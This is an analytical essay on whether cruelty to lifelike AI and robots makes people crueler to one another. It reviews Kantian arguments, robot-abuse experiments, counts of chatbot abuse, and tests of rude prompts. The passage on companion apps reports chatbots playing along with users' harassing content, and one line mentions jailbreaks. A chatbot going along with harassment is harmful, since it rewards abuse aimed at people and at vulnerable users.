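# Whether cruelty to AI that seems conscious makes people crueler to one another

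## The claim and the causal chain behind it

Some philosophers and psychologists think that people who are cruel to lifelike machines may grow crueler to one another, even if the machines feel nothing. For example, a man might talk every evening to a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner, and spend most of the conversation insulting it while it answers mildly. The worry is that he may eventually treat his colleagues and family the same way.

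The claim concerns seemingly conscious AI, meaning AI whose look, voice or conversation leads people to feel that it has experiences, whether or not it does. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) claim that people who treat AI inhumanely may become inhumane toward other humans, and perhaps toward animals too. They call this risk "human depravity" and list it among four major risks tied to AI consciousness and to what people believe about it. The other three are AI suffering, humans losing control of their own affairs, and geopolitical instability. They cite the robot ethicist Kate Darling for the idea, and also Kant, who held that people have an indirect duty not to be cruel to animals. An indirect duty concerns one being but is owed to another.

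Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the worry depends on the empirical hypothesis that dealings with AI can change how someone treats people. Psychologists call such a change carry-over or spillover. A man who insults his chatbot may have been a bully long before he installed it, in which case the insults reveal his character without making it worse. To find carry-over, a researcher would have to compare him with someone much like him who has no chatbot to insult. The claim that cruelty to machines reveals a bad character is easily confused with the claim that it produces one, but only the second would make AI a cause of cruelty between people.

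### Four scenarios

The paper starts from two yes-or-no questions: whether future advanced AI systems will be conscious, and whether society will believe they are. Fernandez and colleagues treat consciousness as the main test of whether an AI is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. On this view, people can wrong an AI if it is conscious, but they would notice only if they believed it was.

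The table below shows the four combinations. Its last column gives the depravity ratings from *Conscious AI & Public Perception*, the draft the authors posted for comment in July 2024, a month before the paper.

| Scenario | Is AI conscious? | Does society believe it is? | Depravity risk (July draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | Yes | Yes | Medium |
| False negative | Yes | No | High |
| False positive | No | Yes | Medium |
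| True negative | No | No | High |

The risk appears in every row because it does not depend on the AI being conscious. It requires only a person who behaves badly and a social actor AI, meaning AI that people deal with socially, such as a chatbot, voice assistant, companion app or social robot. A toaster would not pose this risk, the authors note, because it lacks humanlike features and people cannot have a complex social relationship with it.

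They put the risk highest in the two scenarios where society does not believe AI is conscious, because there are few rules against abusing AI if nearly everyone takes it for a tool. Where society does believe, they expect depravity to be less likely, though still possible. In the true positive scenario, a fringe of bigots might keep denying that AI is conscious and attack it. In the false positive scenario, the deniers would be right, but their behavior toward lifelike machines could still carry over to people.

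The paper's first recommendation is to avoid building conscious AI on purpose. The authors say this policy would reduce the other three risks, but they don't include depravity. This is consistent, because people could still insult chatbots if the policy were followed.

All of these ratings are qualitative judgments. Fernandez and colleagues collected no new data on how often people abuse AI or what happens afterwards, and they offer their table only as a rough guide. In the August version, they lowered the rating for the true negative scenario from high to medium and for the false positive from medium to low, although the argument in the text is almost word for word the same.

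The authors think the world is currently most likely in the true negative scenario. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* supports the part of this that concerns belief. In its five experiments, with 3,455 participants in all, people imagined future AI that nobody could tell apart from a human, and on average they still ascribed very little consciousness to it. However, Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, cites a survey in which about a fifth of US adults judged that sentient AI already exists. The four scenarios leave out these differences between people, which matter because carry-over, if it happens, happens in individual users.

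### From the chatbot to the colleague

The paper bases the hypothesis on *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, a review by the Princeton psychologists Guingrich and Graziano (2024). They argue that whether people perceive a mind in an AI affects how they treat it, and that how they treat it affects how they then treat people. If both are true, perceived consciousness matters for human relations even when the AI isn't conscious.

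There is fairly direct evidence that perceiving a mind in a machine affects how people treat it, though not always by making them kinder. Guingrich and Graziano describe an experiment by Srinivasan and Takayama (2016) in which 48 people watched a film in a room with a robot. The robot brought them food, remarked that the room needed cleaning and asked for help. People who saw the robot as acting of its own accord helped it 50% more quickly. But when Gray and Wegner (2012) described a supercomputer to 45 people, a version with feelings unnerved them more than one that could only act on its own or one that was simply mechanical, which suggests that people who sense feelings in a machine may pull away from it.

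The other link, from how people treat AI to how they treat one another, has less support. Guingrich and Graziano concede that the findings are limited and sometimes indirect. Several of the studies they cite concern children who shout at voice assistants or users who pick up a chatbot's writing style.

They add a mechanism to the literature. In psychology, a schema is a mental model that a person uses to make sense of something and decide how to deal with it. People have a schema for conscious beings, based partly on their own experience. For example, someone who knows that insults hurt assumes that they hurt others too.

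On this account, the chatbot's fluent, personal sentences lead the man to ascribe a mind to it, perhaps without noticing, and this activates the mental model he uses for people. Each evening he rehearses insulting the chatbot with that model active, and he learns again that nothing bad happens, because the chatbot stays polite. When a colleague annoys him, the same model becomes active and brings the rehearsed behavior with it. A man who swears at his printer also rehearses a behavior, but under a different model, which a colleague would not activate.

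This is a hypothesis, and there are simpler alternatives. Guingrich and Graziano mention imitation, since people may copy the manners of an AI they talk to. Reward could also explain much of the carry-over from AI to people. A child who finds that a voice assistant obeys when he shouts may try shouting at his parents, and he may not need to believe the assistant is conscious to do so. If most carry-over is habit of this kind, perceived consciousness has little to do with it.

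The mechanism does not settle whether mistreating AI makes people treat one another worse or better. Guingrich and Graziano distinguish a practice effect, in which doing something to AI makes a person more likely to do it to people, from a relief effect, in which it makes them less likely to. In a relief effect, a man who takes his anger out on a chatbot that responds intelligently feels better and goes easier on his family. Luria and colleagues (2020) have proposed machines for this purpose, including a cushion that vibrates when someone sticks sharp tools into it, and they argue that an object that reacts brings more relief than a pillow does. Guingrich and Graziano doubt the relief effect because they read research on venting as showing that letting anger out does not reduce later aggression and can increase it. They consider a practice effect more likely. Practice could also improve behavior,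 since someone who is patient with a chatbot every day might become more patient with people.

### Belief pulls in two directions

This mechanism is difficult to join to the four scenarios because believing that AI is conscious should have two opposing effects. It should make most people gentler with AI, so fewer would mistreat it, which fits the lower ratings in the scenarios where society believes AI is conscious. But if carry-over works through the mental model for conscious beings, belief should also activate that model more readily, so those who still mistreated AI would carry more of that cruelty over to other people.

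Some evidence suggests this second effect exists. Guingrich and Graziano describe an experiment by Velez and colleagues (2019) in which a kind partner in a video game made players more generous to a stranger afterwards if they thought the partner was human, and less generous if they thought it was a computer. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* likewise suggests that perceived similarity between AI and humans is crucial. Neither compares people who think an AI is conscious with people who don't, so the support is indirect.

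If *m* is the share of users who mistreat AI, and *c* is the share of those users who become crueler to people as a result, then *m* × *c* is the share of all users who become crueler to people by mistreating AI.

- Society does not believe: *m* = 40% and *c* = 10%, so 4% of all users become crueler to people.
- Society believes: *m* = 10% and *c* = 50%, so 5% do.

On these figures, the supposedly safer society does slightly worse. It does worse whenever belief raises *c* by a larger factor than it lowers *m*. In this example, belief cuts mistreatment to a quarter, so carry-over has to rise more than fourfold to reverse the ranking, and it rises fivefold. Nobody has measured either quantity in either kind of society, so the ranking of the scenarios rests on a guess about which changes by the larger factor.

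The guess may be even shakier, because belief might not lower *m* by much. In one future that Fernandez and colleagues sketch, people accept that AI is conscious and treat it the way they treat farmed animals. Such a society could have both widespread mistreatment and strong carry-over. The arithmetic also leaves out relief, which would have to be subtracted. If Luria and colleagues are right that a victim that reacts gives more relief, a victim that seems conscious might give even more, in which case belief would increase the benefit as well as the harm.

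People may respond to an AI as if it had a mind even while denying that it has one. Mind ascription, or treating something as having thoughts or feelings, can be explicit, as a stated belief, or implicit, showing only in how someone responds. Banks (2020) compared the two in *Theory of Mind in Social Robots*. According to Guingrich and Graziano's account, 469 online participants each met one of four agents named Ray, three of them social AIs of varying human likeness and the fourth a human. Participants took five standard tests of how people read other minds, including one about a white lie, and raters checked whether they explained Ray's behavior in terms of mental states. Banks also asked them directly whether Ray had a mind and how confident they were. When the social cues were similar and easy to read, participants' implicit responses to the AIs were much like their responses to the human.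 These responses were not associated with what participants said about Ray's mind.

Comșa similarly compares the impression of a conscious partner to an illusion that persists even in someone who rationally rejects it. If carry-over follows this implicit response, stated belief would change *m* but not *c*. With *c* at 10% in both societies, the invented figures become 4% in the society that does not believe and 1% in the one that does, which restores the ranking of Fernandez and colleagues.

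I would be too much to rest on one survey, however.

The research mostly concerned how people explain behavior. Someone who says that Ray lied to spare a friend's feelings credits Ray with an intention, but may not sense, at any level, that Ray can be hurt. Guingrich and Graziano distinguish agency, the capacity to decide and act, from experience, the capacity to feel, which is the one relevant to cruelty. They note that people attribute agency to robots more readily than experience.

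The survey also compared individuals at one moment, so it doesn't show how people's implicit responses would change if a whole society changed its mind about AI. Banks suggests that deliberating about a robot's mental status may compete with the implicit reaction to it, in which case belief would have some effect on *c* after all. The man who reminds himself every evening that the AI isn't conscious might then carry less of his cruelty over to his colleagues, but he might also feel freer to keep being cruel to the AI.

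## The Kantian argument and its critics

The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant is the best-known source of the idea that cruelty can spread from beings that do not count morally to beings that do. He used it to explain why people should not be cruel to animals. Kant accepted that animals can feel, but he thought that only beings who can reason about how to act are moral patients, so a person cannot wrong an animal.

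In his *Lectures on Ethics*, which survive in his students' notes, Kant considers a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. Kant argues that the man breaks no duty to the dog but damages the humanity he ought to show people, because "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Earlier in the same passage, which *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018) reproduces in another translation, Kant calls animals an "analogue of humanity". He reasons that a dog's long and faithful service resembles merit in a person, so an owner who cares for the dog until it dies practices a duty he has to people.

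Kant also discussed animals in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), in the only text on the subject that he authorized himself, according to *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2004). He lets people kill animals quickly and painlessly, and work them within their strength, but condemns agonizing experiments that serve only speculation. He also says that the duty not to be cruel to animals is, strictly, a duty to oneself. On that wording, a hermit who tortured animals would do wrong even if he never met another person. Writers on robots mostly follow Kant's lectures, where the danger of cruelty to animals is to other people.

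The philosopher Tobias Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, reduces the reasoning to two premises and a conclusion. His first premise is that people who regularly treat animals badly become more likely to treat humans badly. This contains several claims, which are easier to assess separately:

1. Animals in pain move and cry out much as people do, and people respond to both with the same sympathy. (Empirical)
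2. Someone who is repeatedly cruel to animals overrides this sympathy, and it weakens. (Empirical)
3. People whose sympathy has weakened treat one another worse. (Empirical)
4. People ought to avoid making themselves more likely to treat others badly. (Moral)
5. So people ought to avoid cruelty to animals, even if they owe animals nothing. (Conclusion)

Flattery notes that a law based on the moral premise alone would also have to ban a third beer and stressful jobs such as policing. The premise gives people a reason, but other reasons can outweigh it. The size of the effect therefore matters, since a very small increase in cruelty between people would hardly justify a new law.

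### Cause, sign or vice

Kant's lectures also contain a different claim: "We can judge the heart of a man by his treatment of animals." This could be true even if cruelty to animals never changed anyone. Later writers have added a further possibility, which gives three versions of the argument:

- The causal version: cruelty makes a person's character worse. This is the version in the numbered premises, and it fails if there is no carry-over.
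- The expressive version: cruelty reveals a character that was already bad. If this is all it does, preventing the cruelty protects no other people, though noticing it may warn them.
- The intrinsic version: enjoying cruelty is vicious in itself, whatever the person does afterwards.

Research on animal cruelty bears on the first two. Flattery cites a 2014 review by Eleonora Gullone as significant support for a link between violence to animals and violence to people. But very low empathy could lead someone to torture cats as a boy and beat people as an adult, even if the first had no effect on the second. Flattery accepts that such a trait probably explains some cases, and that researchers have neither established nor ruled out that animal cruelty causes later violence. He suggests that abuse could still entrench the trait in people who already have it, which is plausible, but he offers no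 evidence for it.

The evidence supports the expressive version of Kant's argument, that cruelty to animals reveals a cruel character, better than the causal version, that it makes people crueler to one another. Applying Kant's causal argument to robots therefore relies on a premise that nobody has established for animals.

### Darling's proposal

Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, explored whether people's habit of projecting emotions onto robots could lead to limited legal protection for robotic companions, similar to animal abuse laws. In a passage that Flattery quotes, she summarizes Kant's view that people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane themselves, and writes that this "logically extends" to robotic companions.

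Property law already forbids people to smash a neighbor's robot, but it lets them smash their own. A law modeled on animal abuse statutes would forbid both, just as those statutes forbid people to torture their own dogs.

Darling doesn't think the robot is harmed, and she treats the effect on people as an open question. In Freethink's *Meet MIT's Kate Darling*, she asks whether a park where people could attack lifelike robots would be a healthy outlet (a relief effect) or would train their "cruelty muscles" (a practice effect).

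The argument is more fragile for robots than for dogs. If psychologists showed that cruelty to dogs has no effect on how people treat each other, most people would still want to ban it because it hurts dogs. That reason doesn't apply to a machine that feels nothing, so the case for protecting it rests entirely on the argument's empirical premises. Flattery knew of no study showing that treating robots badly causes people to treat humans badly.

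Kant's mechanism also fits some machines better than others. It requires a display of suffering that arouses sympathy, which the cruel person then overrides. A whimpering robot dog provides such a display. A chatbot that answers insults mildly shows little sign of suffering, so its user may have no sympathy to override. The mechanism Guingrich and Graziano propose could still apply, since it requires only that the user apply his mental model of people to the chatbot.

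### Knowing that it is only a machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why killing animals should brutalize someone who sees a clear moral line between animals and people. Enjoying hitting a baseball, he argued, does not make a person more likely to hit someone's head. The dissertation *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* (2004) similarly objects that if likening animals to humans is a mistake, Kant should tell people to stop making it rather than base a duty on it.

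The objection is stronger for robots. The philosopher Paula Sweeney, whom Flattery quotes, points out that people believe an animal's pain behavior comes from pain but explicitly believe that a robot's does not. Someone who smashes robots may then be forming a habit of smashing things he believes feel nothing, which need not affect how he treats people.

Flattery replies that moral reactions depend more on what people see than on what they believe. In 2015, Boston Dynamics released a video of an employee kicking Spot, a four-legged robot, to show that it could keep its balance. Viewers were upset even though they knew Spot was a machine. Nozick's comparison leaves out the behavior that upset them, because a baseball does not stagger and scramble to stay upright.

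This answers only half of the objection. It shows that people can know a robot feels nothing and still react as if it did, but someone who learns to ignore that reaction around robots might still have it around people. The ethicists Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio make a similar point about farmers and abattoir workers, whose jobs involve a sort of violence to animals but who do not turn it on humans. These workers are an imperfect test of Kant's premise, which concerns cruelty, because someone who kills quickly for a living may seldom have to override sympathy for an animal in pain. But their example suggests that people can keep a habit within one setting.

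### If nothing suffers, and if something does

Johnson and Verdicchio mainly object that the comparison with animals is misleading, because animals suffer and robots do not and will not. Danaher (2019), in *Are robots like animals?*, quotes them at length and finds little support for their claim about robots beyond a strong intuition. Nobody can observe another creature's experiences directly, so he thinks behavior is the best evidence of suffering anyone has, for animals and robots alike. In his view, people would have no good reason to deny moral status to a robot that behaved like a sentient animal.

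One can reject Danaher's view and still resist the objection. As Flattery points out, the dog's suffering matters in Kant's argument only because people perceive it and respond to it. If they respond in the same way to a machine that only appears to suffer, the danger to other people is the same. Johnson and Verdicchio have identified a reason to protect animals that may not apply to robots, but it differs from Kant's.

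The opposite worry is that an AI might be a moral patient. If it is, someone who tortures it wrongs the AI, and an account that mentions only his future treatment of people misidentifies whom he wrongs. Critics have long objected to Kant's account of animals on similar grounds. In *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, Korsgaard argues from Kant's own theory that animals are ends in themselves. Philosophers of technology such as Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel have raised the objection about robots.

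Flattery replies that the critics ignore the argument's starting assumption that robots cannot be sentient, which leaves no victim to overlook. This is a fair defense of the proponents' consistency, but it doesn't help anyone who is unsure about the assumption, as people usually are when an AI seems conscious.

A better reply is that a person can condemn cruelty to dogs both because it hurts dogs and because it may harden their owners. The Kantian argument would then be a reason not to treat an AI cruelly, whether or not it is conscious.

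The Kantian argument would be a poor substitute for direct concern for AI, however. If an AI suffered while sorting data on a server and gave no sign of it, people would not have to override any sympathy to keep using it, so the argument would give them no reason to stop.

### Building machines that do not invite it

If lifelike machines could harm people's character, the simplest answer may be to make the machines less lifelike. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, defended a similar position in 2010. By Flattery's account, she argued that robots should be property with no rights, because treating them like humans dehumanizes people and diverts care and resources that people need. She also wanted designers to avoid building robots to which their owners could have moral obligations. Bryson, Margaret Boden and others later produced a set of principles for robotics, including that a robot's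 "machine nature should be transparent".

Flattery draws a stricter rule from the Kantian argument itself. Laws like the one Darling explored would protect the machines that created the risk, so he thinks anyone who accepts the argument should first try to minimize the appearance of sentience. Transparency would not be enough, because people may still flinch when someone kicks a robot dog, even if a clear panel over its circuits shows that it is a machine. Similarly, reminding users that a chatbot is a machine would correct their beliefs but might not change their reactions.

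Johnson and Verdicchio also favor considering limits on design, and note that nobody can redesign animals this way. Danaher agrees that design could reduce carry-over but doubts that it will be easy, because people anthropomorphize almost anything that seems to act for itself and many roboticists want to build humanlike robots. *Flattery* also allows exceptions, such as for a robot that could not provide critical health care without some lifelike features.

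The policy also has a drawback if the machines turn out to feel something, because removing every sign of suffering from a conscious AI would protect users' sympathy by hiding the harm done to the AI. It might not even protect users who insult their chatbots, since the habit could be easier to form when the chatbot never objects.

### Sparrow's asymmetry

Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, tries to explain what is wrong with cruelty to robots without relying on the argument that it makes people crueler to one another. He calls this the "cruel habits" argument and thinks it leads straight into the old dispute over media violence, where each camp is convinced of its own view and scornful of the other.

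Sparrow asks readers to imagine a man with two robot butlers, one white and one black. The man is polite to the white robot but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. Sparrow suspects that many people would call this racist and wrong, even though the robots feel nothing. He explains this judgment with virtue ethics, which evaluates actions by the character behind them. In his account, vices consist partly of feelings and fantasies, so a person who takes pleasure in "torturing" a robot is already being cruel.

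On Sparrow's view, the pleasure someone takes in hitting a robot is worse than the blow itself. The employee who kicked Spot was demonstrating its balance, and nothing suggests that he enjoyed hurting it. His view also doesn't support the fear that cruelty to robots makes people crueler to one another. If Sparrow is right, the man with the butlers has a vice, but he might never treat a person any worse because of it.

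Kindness is different, in Sparrow's view. He imagines someone who cuddles a robot dog, takes it for "walks" and speaks to it gently, and he finds nothing there to admire. He offers two reasons:

- People judge failed attempts at good and evil differently. A bungled attempted murder is nearly as bad as murder, but a hopeless attempt to help is much less admirable than real help.
- Virtue requires practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for knowing what is worth doing and how the world works. Kindness aims at someone's welfare, and a wise person would know that a robot has none. A cruel person needs no such wisdom to be cruel.

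The comparison with attempted murder is weaker than it seems, because a would-be murderer thinks his victim can die. Someone who knowingly shoots a mannequin has not attempted murder, and someone who beats a robot he knows feels nothing has not attempted to hurt it. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, similarly objects that deliberate cruelty requires knowledge too, including knowledge of the thing one means to harm. If treating a robot well does not count as kindness because the person knows it cannot benefit, it is not obvious why treating it badly should count as cruelty when he knows it cannot suffer.

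Sparrow can reply that the pleasure a cruel person takes in an image of suffering reveals something about them, but then pleasure in an image of kindness should too. He concedes that being kind to a robot is "some evidence of a kind disposition". Coeckelbergh compares practicing kindness on robots to training in a flight simulator, where pilots acquire real skills without flying, and Sparrow accepts that a person might become kind this way. His asymmetry between kindness and cruelty therefore concerns only whether the acts deserve moral judgment in themselves. Both could be equally good evidence of character, and equally able to change it, even if only cruelty deserved such a judgment.

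Sparrow had not tested how many people share his intuition, though audiences at his talks suggested it was fairly common. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested it with 146 US adults. They wrote 40 short descriptions of people dealing with robots and sorted them into ten levels, from least to most morally acceptable. Each participant read four descriptions from a single level and rated the character of the person in each on scales from 1 to 10. The average rating was about 3.1 at the worst level and 7.9 at the best, almost equally far from the midpoint of 5.5, so participants praised good treatment of robots about as much as they condemned bad treatment.

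The experiment had only about 15 people at each level, and answers to the three questions about how acceptable an action was were barely consistent (their reliability score was 0.288, where researchers usually want at least 0.7). Wang and colleagues also rely on a cubic curve, which they describe as symmetrical, having fitted the ratings best. But every cubic curve is symmetrical about some point, and that point need not be where praise turns into blame, so the raw averages are better evidence. These averages count against Sparrow's impression that his intuition is common, but they do not refute his argument, which concerns how people should judge.

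Sparrow makes one exception, for a person who reasonably mistakes a robot for something that can benefit from kindness. That person's kindness may be real. In 2020 he thought engineers were a long way from building robots that could cause such a mistake for more than a moment. He was thinking of machines that pass for animals or people, but a user may know that she is talking to a chatbot and still be unsure whether it feels anything. If that doubt is reasonable, her politeness could count as kindness by Sparrow's standard.

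## How people treat machines that seem to feel

On Kant's account, cruelty to a machine can harden people only if they feel some sympathy for it. Darling saw plenty of sympathy at a Geneva conference workshop she ran with Hannes Gassert, using five Pleos, toy dinosaurs that squirm and whimper when lifted by the tail. Darling (2021) recalls in *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?* that about 30 people split into five groups, named their robots and dressed them up for a fashion show. After a coffee break, the organizers announced that the robots had misbehaved and needed a beating, then uncovered a knife, a hammer and a hatchet.

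Everyone at first refused to harm the robots. One participant took out her robot's batteries and explained, a little sheepishly, that she wanted to spare it the pain. Another woman agreed to hammer another group's Pleo robot to save her own, but stopped mid-swing and petted it. A man took the hatchet to his group's robot only after the organizers threatened to destroy all five.

After the workshop, everyone agreed that a Pleo was an unfeeling machine, and most thought it would be ridiculous to protect robots by law. Darling says the workshop "wasn't science". It had no comparison group, and concern for each other may have made participants reluctant to smash the robots as much as concern for the robots did, since few people want to destroy a toy that strangers have just made a hat for.

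### Striking a Hexbug

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) tested the reaction under more controlled conditions in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*. They asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like robotic toy, and then to hit it with a mallet. They timed how long each person hesitated and scored a refusal as one second longer than the longest hesitation.

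The experiment had six conditions. The Hexbug either moved or stayed still while people watched it, and each person read one of two stories about it or none. In one story, the robot was named Frank, he was friendly and easily distracted, and his favorite color was red. The other described an "object" that had wandered around the lab for months and had behaved oddly since it got out of the building.

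| Comparison | Mean hesitation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frank story / no story | 5.44 s / 3.53 s | p < 0.045, one-tailed |
| Object story / no story | 6.06 s / 3.53 s | p < 0.047, one-tailed |
| Moving / still | 4.84 s / 5.13 s | Not significant |
| Either story / no story, still robots only | 6.45 s / 2.58 s | p < 0.004, survives correction |
| High / low empathic concern | 6.39 s / 3.55 s | p < 0.005, survives correction |

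The overall effect of the stories is marginal. The study used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would have roughly doubled those p-values to about 0.09, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The effect was much clearer for robots that stayed still, where it remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, the researchers looked at that subset only after running their main tests. They had expected movement to make people hesitate, but it didn't. They suggest that some participants may simply have disliked bugs.

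The result for empathic concern, a tendency to feel compassion for others, matters most here. If people had hesitated only for fear of breaking lab equipment, compassionate people should not have hesitated longer than anyone else. However, participants filled in the questionnaire measuring empathic concern after the mallet task, and someone who had just balked at hitting Frank might have described herself as more compassionate than usual. Darling and colleagues assume that the order made no difference because the questionnaire measures a stable trait.

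The experiment therefore suggests that some people have to override sympathy to strike a robot, as Kant's argument requires. It did not test whether overriding that sympathy changes them. Apart from the survey, each session ended when the participant struck the Hexbug or refused, and the researchers didn't compare anyone's empathy before and after.

### What observers make of robot abuse

Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, warn that an experiment in which people are told to destroy a cheap robot may measure obedience rather than abuse. They showed people videos instead. For a spoof in which engineers torment a humanoid robot, the effects studio Corridor Digital had filmed a human actor and then replaced him with a computer-generated machine. The same abuse could therefore be shown with either a human or a robot as the victim. Each of the 127 people in the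 analysis saw one version, which had 14 clips of abuse, ranging from insults to gunfire, followed by two clips in which the victim fights back.

On a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required", participants rated abuse of the human 2.40 on average and abuse of the robot 2.53, and the difference was not significant. I would not conclude that people think the two are equally bad, because nobody had to compare them. A participant who saw only the robot may have judged the kicking unacceptable by the standards for treating robots. Bartneck and Keijsers also excluded 39 people, most of whom found the footage unrealistic. With everyone included, people were slightly more tolerant of abusing the robot, but the difference was still not significant (p = 0.076). Participants were clearly less tolerant of retaliation by the robot (2.99) than by the human (3.74).

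The reasons people give when they judge robot abuse seem to depend on what the robot looks like. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 201 people one of three short videos of robot abuse. Those who saw a mechanical spider mostly discussed whether it could feel and whether anyone had damaged property. Those who saw a two-legged robot or a humanoid talked more about the character of the people attacking it.

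Some participants suggested on their own that mistreating machines makes people crueler. One wrote that mistreating a humanlike object was a "slippery slope" to treating living things the same way. Another thought that a person who wants to treat a robot badly probably wants to treat people badly too, which makes cruelty to robots a sign of cruelty to people rather than a cause of it.

The robots' looks may not explain all of this, because the abuse also differed. In the spider video, someone pulled off the robot's legs one by one. In the other two, people laughed as they kicked and shoved the robot, and laughter draws attention to a person's character fairly directly. *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, a later paper by Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), reports the laughter and sorts the answers by moral outlook. Participants who put more weight on tradition and authority also criticized the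 abusers' character when the robot looked humanlike. The later paper appears to use the same 201 people, since their number, average age and sex ratio match, so it should not count as a replication.

These surveys show that many people find the depravity claim plausible. They are not evidence that it is true, because the participants were guessing about the effects of cruelty without data.

### How often people abuse machines

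People who flinch at a video may behave differently alone with a chatbot. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, searched 600,000 conversations between US customers and a conversational system for abusive keywords. They found abuse in about 5%, most of it sexually explicit, and cite earlier estimates of 11% and 30%. The estimates may differ partly because researchers count different things as abuse. Cercas Curry and Rieser's categories include insults such as "stupid bitch", but also questions such as "Are you gay?", which may be rude without being cruel.

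Much of the abuse is sexual or gendered. In *ConvAbuse* (2021), annotators labeled 6,837 examples from conversations with three systems. Sexual harassment was the most common type of abuse, at about 40%, followed by sexism at 19% and attacks on the system's intelligence at 12%. A system with a female name and voice received significantly more sexual harassment and sexism than one with no gender markers. It also received more than ELIZA, an old text chatbot with a female-sounding name, so a name alone may not be enough to provoke such abuse. The three systems also differed in other ways, so it is hard to be sure that gender was the cause.

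The largest recent count of chatbot mistreatment comes from *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026), an audit of 777,453 English conversations from 2023. A word filter and a moderation program together flagged about 5% of users' messages, but many of these, such as requests for racist jokes, were not aimed at the chatbot. After narrowing the filters and correcting for false alarms, Zeng and colleagues estimated that users mistreated the chatbot in 0.90% of messages.

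Even this figure includes jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules, which need not involve cruelty. But the true rate could be considerably higher, because the researchers found four missed cases among the 29 messages they checked that neither filter had flagged. The conversations also came from public sites where people test and compare chatbots, and testers may provoke a chatbot on purpose.

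Some of the hostility looks like frustration that builds during a conversation. The word filter flagged insults, threats and similar language in 0.84% of first messages and 1.25% of twelfth messages. Abuse also varied widely between chatbots, from 0.54% of conversations with an early Claude model to 7.21% with a small open model. Most of this variation was already present in users' first messages, before the chatbot had replied, so Zeng and colleagues attribute it mainly to the kinds of users each model attracts. The variation is therefore weak evidence that people are kinder to a more convincing conversationalist.

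None of these sources gives the share of users who mistreat AI, the *m* in the earlier arithmetic. They count messages or conversations, and the logs that Zeng and colleagues used do not identify users. A rate of 1% could mean that one user in a hundred sends only abusive messages, or that every user sends one abusive message in a hundred. Someone who insults a chatbot every evening might plausibly carry that cruelty over to people, but the logs could contain thousands of such users or hardly any.

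Companion apps come closer to his case. In *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), Chu, Gerard and colleagues analyzed more than 30,000 conversations with Replika, Character.AI and similar chatbots, which users had posted to Reddit in 2022 and 2023. About 27% contained harassment, violence, sexual content or self-harm that a moderation program scored as extreme. Users usually introduced this content. The chatbots played along with about 45% of the harassment and rarely refused. This breakdown is rough because the model that classified their replies matched human judgment only 61% of the time.

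People tend to post their most shocking or funniest conversations, so the 27% isn't a reliable estimate for ordinary users. A moderation program also has trouble telling abuse from role-play. In one example, a user says he has murdered the chatbot's entire family, and the chatbot calls him a monster. He may be enjoying its apparent distress, or he may be using it to write a horror story.

Reports of attacks on physical robots are mostly anecdotes, so they don't show how often such attacks happen. Bartneck and Keijsers mention a hitchhiking robot that vandals destroyed in Philadelphia and a security robot that a drunk man assaulted in a California parking lot. In the most informative case, children in a Japanese shopping mall kicked a humanoid robot called Robovie and blocked its path. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children who had abused the robot. Most saw it as humanlike,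 and about half believed it could perceive what they were doing.

These children sensed a mind in the robot and attacked it anyway, and some may have been attracted by its reactions. This complicates the idea that people treat a machine better when they sense a mind in it. But the interviews covered only children who had abused the robot, so they can't show whether the children who left it alone saw more or less of a mind in it.

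### Whether rudeness pays

Users might also have a practical reason to be rude. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. It got 84.8% right when the prompt was very rude (for example, "Hey gofer, figure this out") and 80.8% when it was very polite. If insults reliably produced better answers, users would be rewarded for them, and that reward is one way the habit might spread to how they treat people.

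The advantage, originally two questions out of 50, mostly disappeared in later tests. When Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reran the questions in a follow-up, the gap shrank to 0.4 percentage points. They also tested four models on 570 questions and added threats, such as telling the model it would be destroyed if it answered wrongly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
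|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

Threats slightly raised one model's score and lowered another's by 11 points. Other researchers have also found little benefit from rudeness. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o scored 89.04% with rude prompts and 88.70% with polite ones. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested three other models. Most differences were not significant, and very rude prompts generally did slightly worse.

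All of these models are now old or small, so the results may not hold for the ones people mostly use. But there is no good evidence that abuse gets better answers. Some users may still believe it does, because the original result was surprising enough to remember, and that belief could encourage abuse as much as if it were true.

### How designers have responded

For years, Apple's voice assistant Siri replied "I'd blush if I could" when a user called it a bitch. UNESCO used the line as the title of a 2019 report on gender and technology, and Apple changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that", which is no longer flirtatious but still isn't an objection. Critics have also complained that voice assistants teach children to bark commands. According to Darling, Google and Amazon responded with optional features that encourage children to say the "magic word".

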